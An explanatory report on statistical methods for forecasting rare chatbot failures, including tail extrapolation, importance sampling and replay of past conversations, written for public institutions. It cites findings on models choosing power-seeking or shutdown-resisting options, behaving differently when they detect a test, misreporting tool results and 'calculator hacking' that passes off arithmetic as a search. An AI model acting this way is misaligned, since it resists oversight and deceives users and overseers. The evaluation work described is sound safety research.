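A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question can get both good and bad answers. A question's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer shows a given bad behaviour.

If a chatbot gives a bad answer to a question one time in a thousand, a tester who asks the question once has a 99.9% chance of seeing a good answer. If 5,000 people then ask it, the chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

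Asking each question only once also can't distinguish a question that goes wrong once in a hundred tries from one that goes wrong once in a billion, because both will almost certainly pass. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) put 90 prompts to each model 100 times, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the number of failures to expect in use.

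### Three ways to describe the risk

Jones and colleagues describe the risk from n questions in three ways. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them:

W = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

This matters most when many people may repeat the same question, for instance because a newspaper has printed it.

Behaviour frequency is the share of questions whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ:

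B = share of questions with p > τ

With τ at 50%, it counts only questions that go wrong more often than not.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if people ask each of the n questions once:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single question is risky. If each of 100,000 questions has an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the worst-query risk is 0.002% but the aggregate risk is 86%.

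Testers can calculate all three forecasts from one curve, Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Q(n) itself is the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals τ and take 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random from the test results for ordinary questions and from the forecast curve for rarer ones.

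### From ten scores to a line

The testers first estimate the elicitation probability of every test question. They then convert each one to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The score can rise without limit while the probability stays below 1, so a line drawn through the scores never gives an impossible probability.

Next, they rank the scores and keep the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 questions, the top score represents about one question in 1,000, the second about one in 500, and so on. They fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

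ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, and a is negative because fewer questions reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score of the worst question in n, and reversing the conversion gives its probability:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The line depends on an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which each equal increase in score reduces the number of questions above that score by the same factor. They justify this choice by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, which is a reason to try the pattern but doesn't prove that it holds.

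Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer would not reveal it.

Suppose, using two points instead of ten, that the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). Asking ten times as many questions reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, every further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third.

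| Number of questions | Exponent | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | 74% |

The aggregate risks assume that the same curve describes all the questions. At a threshold of 10%, the behaviour frequency is about one question in 2.6 million.

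On this curve, about 90% of the expected failures come from questions at least as bad as the worst in a typical thousand. A test of 1,000 questions would contain only about one such question, and the chatbot would probably pass.

### How the forecasts compared with larger tests

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic developed them from. The behaviour they tested for was a reply containing one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate its probability from the tested model's word probabilities, without sampling any answers.

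The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extends the curve.

| Result | Line through ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
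| Behaviour frequency, mean log error from 1,000 questions | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, mean log error from 1,000 questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, so the mean errors for worst-query risk correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The line came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the mean error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

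Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 questions reduced the line's mean log error by 0.68, but the bell curve's by only 0.08. When the team forecast the risk at 90,000 questions from a test of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

A model can give the same harmful information in different words, so checking for one particular sentence can miss it. The team therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per question and searching them for a telltale word. The forecasts had a mean log error of 0.17, against 0.47 for assuming that the worst question in the test was also the worst in deployment. But this test covered at most 10,000 questions, and it couldn't detect probabilities much below one in 500, which limits how large the log errors can be.

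The last set of experiments involved no hostile users. A model wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given these instructions and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or move its own data elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. When that probability had stayed below 50% throughout the test, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where developers most need a forecast. Neither method was clearly better at forecasting averages over groups of ten questions.

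### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the actual worst probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

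This is a much poorer record than in the original experiments, perhaps partly because 44 prompts are fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. Their requests on each topic also came from one model following one set of instructions, while real users write many different kinds of prompts. A public chatbot's traffic is more like WildChat in this respect.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. One is luck in which questions make the top ten. With ten scores, this makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. Another is curvature, when the scores of rarer questions bend away from the line. Curvature can make forecasts too high or too low. On several other measures from WildChat, such as reply length, they were too high.

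A third part comes from kinds of question missing from the test. Suppose 0.05% of a chatbot's traffic concerns one obscure benefit, and the chatbot gets those questions wrong 30% of the time. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 61% chance of including none of them, but 100,000 real questions will include about 50. If the test includes none, the line is based only on the other questions, and its forecast of 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 is far too low.

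Checking whether the line is straight before relying on it takes a lot of data, as Zhou (2026) found in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape of the tail of its toxicity scores considerably. The pilot passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank by a factor of 30, to almost nothing. After a transformation that removed the scores' upper limit, the tails of all four models were close to the Gumbel pattern or slightly lighter. A slightly lighter tail would make a forecast somewhat too high. This result modestly supports the assumption, though for a different kind of score.

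*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was much easier than predicting the worst case among a million unfamiliar questions, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both.

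Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Their first attempts on real prompts ruined the models, which replied mostly in asterisks. A gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact. A city that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it.

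### Errors that give no warning

The method works only if the test includes questions with moderately high elicitation probabilities, which it uses to forecast worse ones. Many of a public chatbot's errors may not follow this pattern. When the search misses the page with the rule, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, as New York's chatbot did when ten people asked about housing vouchers. The elicitation probability is then near 1 for that question, even if it is near 0 for the other questions in the test.

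Forecasting also adds little for common errors. If a chatbot consistently gets one question in twenty wrong, a test of 100 questions will almost certainly include some of the questions it fails, and the worst-query risk is already close to 100%. The method is more useful for severe errors that the test hasn't produced, such as telling a landlord to change the locks on a tenant.

Questions about prohibitions suit this forecasting method fairly well. When the chatbot begins its reply with "yes" or "no", testers can read the probability of the wrong word directly if the supplier reveals it. They would need to do this with the retrieved pages in the prompt, and separately check how often the guardrails catch the wrong answer.

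### When the questions change

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment questions from the same source, and state that they did not study what happens when the two differ. The questions people ask a public chatbot will often differ from those it was tested on. A new law changes both what people ask and which answers are right. A flood or a bank failure brings questions that nobody asked the month before. America.gov's first day shows how quickly news coverage can draw attention to one sensitive subject.

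A small change in the questions users ask can make a forecast fail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of questions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A close match between this month's questions and last month's is therefore weak evidence that a forecast still holds.

They also show how to allow for a limited increase in high-risk questions. If an operator is confident that questions at each high level of risk will become at most ten times as common, it can forecast for ten times as many questions. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 questions would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. This adjustment doesn't help with an entirely new kind of question, because its previous frequency was zero and any multiple of zero is still zero.

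Using easy questions to forecast failures on hard ones is also risky. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the severity of factual errors in 21 models and used their errors on easy questions to predict the number of serious errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. Harder questions increased errors at every level of severity, and this increase could not be predicted from the easy questions. Wang extrapolated severity rather than elicitation probability, but an operator who tests routine questions to forecast failures on sensitive ones would face the same problem.

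Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as real questions come in. This would pick up gradual changes, though on the first day of a crisis the new questions would arrive before anyone had tested them. (Operators can also replay earlier conversations through a new version before release.)

### Marking rare errors

A computer can search for a fixed sentence or word, but deciding whether an answer about tax is wrong takes judgement. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions produces 100,000 answers, and at ten minutes each, people would need about 16,700 hours to mark them. Even then, 100 samples can't measure a probability of one in a million. Most questions would show no failures, and an estimated probability of zero has no finite score to plot. Ways to measure a single question's failure probability with fewer marked answers would help, and *Estimating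 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates in the forecast.

A model judge is fast, but its false alarms can outnumber the bad answers it catches. Suppose it catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one question has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad answer and another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the judge will flag about 1% of the answers to each. The ten highest scores would then mostly reflect the judge's mistakes, and so would the line fitted to them.

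*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that even a much better judge isn't enough. If one item in 1,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags one good item in 1,000, about half of the items it flags are false alarms.

Subtracting the false alarms, as Lee and colleagues do for average accuracy, requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. To measure a rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to mark about 3.8 million good answers. Having people check only the flagged answers is easier. In the example, the judge would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 answers, and checking those would take about 170 hours.

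Checking flagged answers doesn't reveal the errors that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a working system. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero, so people would also have to check a sample of the unflagged answers. If the judge misses the same error every time, the question that causes it gets the lowest possible score and never enters the forecast.

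### An estimate without a guarantee

If testers ask 1,000 random questions once each and see no failures, the zero-failure bound is 0.3%, or up to 300 failures in 100,000 questions. The line in the worked example predicts an average of 0.13 failures. The forecast is so much lower because it uses probabilities too small to show up in a pass-or-fail test and assumes that the line continues. Unlike the forecast, the bound has a stated confidence level and needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for the forecast to later work.

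Small changes in the highest scores can greatly change a forecast. If the worst question in 1,000 had a probability of one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would rise from 1.7% to 10%. If the probability were one in 50,000, the forecast would fall to 0.13%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of how success rates vary to predict results over a huge number of attempts from a small sample. The method concerns repeated attempts more than new questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the share of prompts in a specified distribution that lead to severe behaviour, without access to the model's internals. Both methods could reduce the need to extrapolate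 along a line, but testers would still have to specify which questions people will ask.

A forecast can still help testers decide where to look next. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between two models for writing test questions, a cheap one that could write many questions and an expensive one that could write fewer but better questions. They picked the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. An operator could similarly forecast the risk in each slice and put most of the next round of questions where the forecast is highest.

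## Estimating how often one question goes wrong

A forecast of rare failures starts from the elicitation probability of each test question. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the question n times and count the bad answers. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (pn))

| Elicitation probability | Answers needed for a 10% error | Marking time at 10 minutes each |
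|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1,650 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100,000 | 16,700 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 million | 167,000 hours |

Repeating the question and counting the failures is good enough for common errors, such as the New York chatbot's wrong answer on housing vouchers. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 tries, estimating its rate to within 10% takes about a million answers, and marking them would occupy more than 80 people for a year.

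### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique for measuring rare events. Testers draw answers from a second model, altered so that failures are common, and then correct for the alteration. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. Let P(x) be the probability that the real model writes answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it is good. The estimate from n answers is

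p̂ = [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)] / n

An answer's weight is P(x)/Q(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes a particular bad answer 2,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts for only 1/2,000. On average, this weighting corrects for the higher frequency, provided the altered model can produce every bad answer that the real one can.

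In an ideal case, the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the altered model makes every bad answer exactly 2,000 times as likely, so it fails 20% of the time. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 100 bad ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Only the number of bad answers varies from sample to sample, so the relative error is √(0.8 / (0.2 × 500)), or about 9%. One person could mark the 500 answers in about two weeks. Plain repetition would need 1.25 million answers to reach the same relative error.

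### When the sample misses a kind of failure

Suppose a landlord asks whether he can change the locks on a tenant who owes rent. The real model gives two kinds of bad answer, each once in 20,000 tries. One says he can, and the other says he can after giving written notice. The altered model gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 tries.

In 199 out of 200 samples of 500 answers, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining sample, it usually appears once, with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 1 in 100, which is 100 times too high. The estimates would average to the true rate over endless repetitions, but a tester has only one sample.

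Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If the altered model fails at rate r, then

(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / n

The first part shrinks as failures become more common. In the second part, D measures how unevenly the altered model raises the chances of different bad answers. D is zero in the ideal case and about 5,000 in the landlord example. Using the altered model in that example gives a relative error of about 700%, compared with about 450% for plain repetition with 500 answers.

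The tester will probably not notice, because in a sample without the second kind, the weights are nearly equal, D appears to be zero and the calculated error is still small. Mixing some of the real model into the altered one makes it possible for every kind of failure to appear, but doesn't guarantee that each kind will appear in 500 tries.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured real cases of this. They had Qwen3-8B write short pieces of code and used large plain samples to count how often the code was insecure. In two of the 12 cases that involved whole functions, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs found in the direct count. In the first, two versions of importance sampling estimated the failure rate at 1% to 2% of its directly measured value. One version's 95% interval covered only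 0.8% to 2% of that value, because an interval calculated from a sample cannot account for failures missing from it. In the second, one version gave 11 times the direct rate.

Their alternative is to measure how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extend that trend back to the real model. This method put 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of the direct count, including both of the cases above. Its worst estimates were about an eighth of the direct rate and five times that rate. Importance sampling was usually closer when failures took only one form.

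### Results on 313 harmful requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, reports the most thorough test of importance sampling on chatbot-style answers. The researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaking. They first collected the answer each model produces when it always chooses the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and used a model judge to grade them.

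| Model | Requests where the single answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Tests that ask each question once therefore miss most of the questions that can go wrong. They can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. The figures in the last column may be too high, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to have received a harmful answer.

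The researchers next estimated each request's failure rate from 1,000 answers by an altered model and compared the estimate with the rate in the 10,000 plain answers. Most of the estimates were close. Overall, importance sampling matched plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This saving is useful, but far smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the ideal case. Real weights are uneven, and the researchers tuned one altered model on a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them. If 500 samples give as precise an estimate as 10,000 plain ones, the relative error at a rate of 1 in 10,000 is still about 100%. An estimate with that error can distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100, but not from 1 in 5,000.

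The comparison was also weakest for the rarest failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains about one failure, and seeing one gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers acknowledge this noise. They also left out requests with no failures in the plain sample, so the estimates for those requests were not tested.

A smaller experiment tested errors more like those of a public chatbot. It used 20 leading questions designed to make a model invent facts, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus, and another 20 designed to make it agree too readily with the user. On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain repetition at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest failures.

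### The same question in other words

The researchers also had a language model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without changing their meaning. Rewording often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

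The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, just as the lowest of many slice scores tends to be too low. To check for this, the researchers took 100 plain samples for the original wording of each of 100 requests and another 100 for its worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings, and Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%, so luck does not explain the difference.

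A precise failure rate for one wording can therefore badly mislead testers about a subject. If people use 26 wordings equally often, and one fails 19% of the time while the others never fail, the average rate is 0.7%. A tester who measured only one of the other 25 would find no failures. Spreading the samples over many wordings is better than measuring one very accurately.

### Altering the model in rounds

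Yang and colleagues adjust the altered model in rounds. After each round, they check how often failures appear and how uneven the weights are, then change how far the next version may depart from the real model. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were simple, such as a text containing a particular word, because the researchers could then work out the true rate very precisely from the model's token probabilities.

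One test used ten words that each had a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text. The method typically needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true chance, while plain repetition needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the altered model, the method took hundreds of times less computation.

The benefit was much smaller for events that were less rare. The chance of three words appearing in a set order, for example, was about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 256 samples instead of 29,000 for this event, but with training included it used more than twice as much computing as plain repetition. Training for each single-word event also took 38,400 samples, and a program checked these for the word. If the event were a wrong answer about eviction, a person or a model judge would have to assess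 the training samples too, and the saving in marking time would disappear.

### Moving samples without a second model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every answer from the real model. They pause when the answers are partly written and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some partial answers and drop others, to put more effort into the groups that seem more likely to fail.

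Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers seem to be heading for failure, and together they carry 1% of the total weight. The tester replaces them with 500 copies that share that 1%, and keeps 500 of the others, which share the remaining 99%. The model then finishes all 1,000 answers, and the estimate is the total weight of the bad answers. The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisier.

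The gains so far are modest. On a story prompt that led to a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain repetition. It grouped partial answers using the model's internal workings. A version that used only the toxicity score was less than half as efficient as plain repetition. Even with the best version, estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples varied by more than the rate itself.

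A clear advantage of this approach is that testers can reuse the samples if they widen the definition of failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. Two methods whose sampling was designed around the original definition then underestimated the rate by about 60%, while the best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%. Public bodies will also have to change their definition of failure whenever a law changes, or when lawyers decide that an answer omitting an income limit should count as wrong.

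### Scoring estimates that are too low

An estimate ten times too high leads an institution to waste effort on a safe question, while one ten times too low may lead it to release a dangerous answer. Researchers who compare methods against known rates therefore have to decide how much worse the second mistake is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a penalty for an estimate p̂ when the true rate is p:

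penalty = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

Raising α increases the penalty for underestimates. Without the tiny constant ε, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate get the same penalty at α = 1.5, while at α = 2 the underestimate's penalty is 4.8 times as large. The constant keeps the penalty finite when a method finds no failures and reports zero. An honest best estimate still gets the best expected score, so deliberate exaggeration does not help.

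The best method depended on the choice of α. On very small models, a new method with little bias did best or tied for best at α = 1.5, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better at α = 2. These experiments measured the chance that a random input would produce a particular next token, which is a different problem from repeating one question. But the scoring rule would apply equally well to importance sampling, which usually gives too low an estimate when it misses a kind of failure.

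### What a public institution could use

The first obstacle is access, because importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models. The version tested on the 313 requests also requires the real model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that suppliers of commercial models may not provide this access. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude, so the government would probably have to ask Anthropic to do the sampling. Testing an open model instead would measure a different chatbot's failure rate. A city that runs an open model on its own computers could do the sampling itself.

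The rest of the system is easier to include. Testers can put the retrieved pages into the prompt, run each sampled answer through the guardrails, and count an answer as a failure only if it is bad and gets through. They would have to test the search separately.

Wrong official information is also harder to sample than the harmful content in most of these tests. An answer may state its verdict before mentioning an income limit, give an old threshold, confuse two benefits or leave out a deadline. An altered model that invents facts more often won't necessarily leave out conditions more often, so sampling from it could easily miss some of these errors.

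Testers can partly check for this with wrong answers they already have from complaints or earlier tests. They can calculate the probability of any text under both models, so they can find the weight of a known wrong answer without sampling. In the landlord example, most wrong answers in the sample would have a weight of 1/4,000, and a known one with a weight of 5 would reveal the gap. This check works only for kinds of error that somebody has already seen.

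Measuring a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 is also not always worthwhile. If 200 people a year ask the question, that rate means about one bad answer every 50 years. Asking it 300 times without a failure would give a zero-failure bound of 1%, or at most two bad answers a year, which may be enough. The more elaborate methods make sense for questions that very many people ask, or for those where a single bad answer could do extreme harm.

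Even when precise, these estimates cover only the questions that testers chose, and applying them to other questions requires a forecast and its assumptions. Sampling 500 answers to each of the 16 questions on Alaska's short list would mean marking 8,000 answers. If the court instead drew 8,000 questions at random from its transcripts, asked each once and found no bad answers, it would have an upper bound of about 0.04% on the failure rate across everything people ask.

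## Replaying real conversations before release

An institution that keeps transcripts can test a new version of its chatbot on questions people have really asked before releasing it. OpenAI does this on a large scale and calls it deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The team takes recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details and picks user messages uniformly at random. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. A model judge with fixed instructions then measures how often each known kind occurs, and the team uses that rate as the forecast for the new model. After release, they run the same judge on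 real conversations to check the forecast.

Past conversations include requests that no tester would think to put on a list of slices, each about as often as people really make it. With GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI's models began to use a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the sum as a search. No existing test looked for this "calculator hacking", but it showed up when the team later replayed conversations from before the release.

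Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9% in every group.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as often as chance would. Replay's typical error was also modest. OpenAI's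 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 7 or 15.

It was harder to beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These five categories include a good forecast and the worst one:

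| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that invented tool results would triple. For the last two rows, it predicted a fall, but the rates rose. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

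To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates but didn't, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A city's chatbot may be easier to replay faithfully, because it usually searches pages that the city controls. A chatbot that looks up a user's tax account would be harder, because the account may have changed since the conversation. Any operator can run the same check by first replaying the current version's conversations through that same version.

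An accurate forecast of the judge's verdicts may still be a poor forecast of the real failure rate. If the judge overlooks an error before release, it will probably overlook it afterwards too, so the predicted and measured rates will agree even though both miss the error. OpenAI's categories cover disallowed content and various kinds of deception, and an honest mistake about an income limit would fit none of them. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that replay can forecast wrong official information. An operator would need experts to mark a sample of the replayed answers.

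*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system closer to a public chatbot. Engineers ran the same past customer-support traffic through an old assistant and its replacement, and compared how often each created five kinds of risk, including risks in answers about tax and refunds. During development, one version of the replacement passed the checks on correctness and on keeping to its sources but failed a separate risk check, and the engineers did not release it more widely.

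### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the public WildChat collection as a substitute. Its users had free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then used a model to check the replies for 19 categories of failure and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

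The predictions were within a factor of about eleven of the real rate 95% of the time, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, since the rates differed by up to 10,000 times, but not to tell whether a new version fails twice as often. In a similar test on three of the models, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

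Predictions were worst for six categories involving tool use and multi-step tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat has few such conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. A city that adds appointment booking to its chatbot would have the same problem with its own logs, because nobody in them has booked an appointment.

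### How rare a failure can replay reveal?

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, one failure corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. But if that were the true rate, the sample would contain no failures 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the true rate has to be about 0.003%:

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.95

This is the zero-failure bound used in the other direction.

People may not notice a new kind of failure from a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, this stricter standard also gave a limit of about 0.003%, or 20 expected cases.

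This limit applies to the failure rate across all traffic, and the limit for a single slice is much higher. A slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic supplies about 100 of the 100,000 conversations. Even if the new version answers all of them well, the upper limit on its failure rate for that slice is 3%. Most public chatbots also have far fewer conversations to replay. With 15,000 conversations and no failures, the overall limit is 0.02%.

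### Questions missing from the logs

A larger sample helps with rare questions, but neither replay nor forecasting from a small test can anticipate new ones, such as questions about a benefit that has not started yet. Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates often varied more between weeks of the same release than between successive releases, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations. But for a tax chatbot before a filing deadline, conversations from the same weeks last year may be more useful.

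The old chatbot also affects what the logs contain. If it refused every question about inheritance tax, users will have asked few follow-up questions about gifts and exemptions, so replay can't show how a new version would answer them. The old replies also stay in the conversations that the new version continues. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of using another model's conversations by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The effect was small compared with the errors from the replay set-up, but the two models were versions of the same product. Replacing a scripted menu with a chatbot that composes its answers would change users' behaviour much more.

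Some people's questions never enter the logs. OpenAI left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed it to use their data. On a public service, people with the most sensitive questions, such as migrants unsure whether they have a right to hospital treatment, may be the most likely to avoid leaving a record. Testers have to write their own questions for these cases and for new laws and features.

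### A new chatbot without logs

Before launch, an institution has no chatbot conversations of its own. It can use other records of what people ask, but each has its own bias.

| Substitute | Advantage | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on the institution's website | Many examples in people's own words | A few keywords, with nothing about the person's circumstances |
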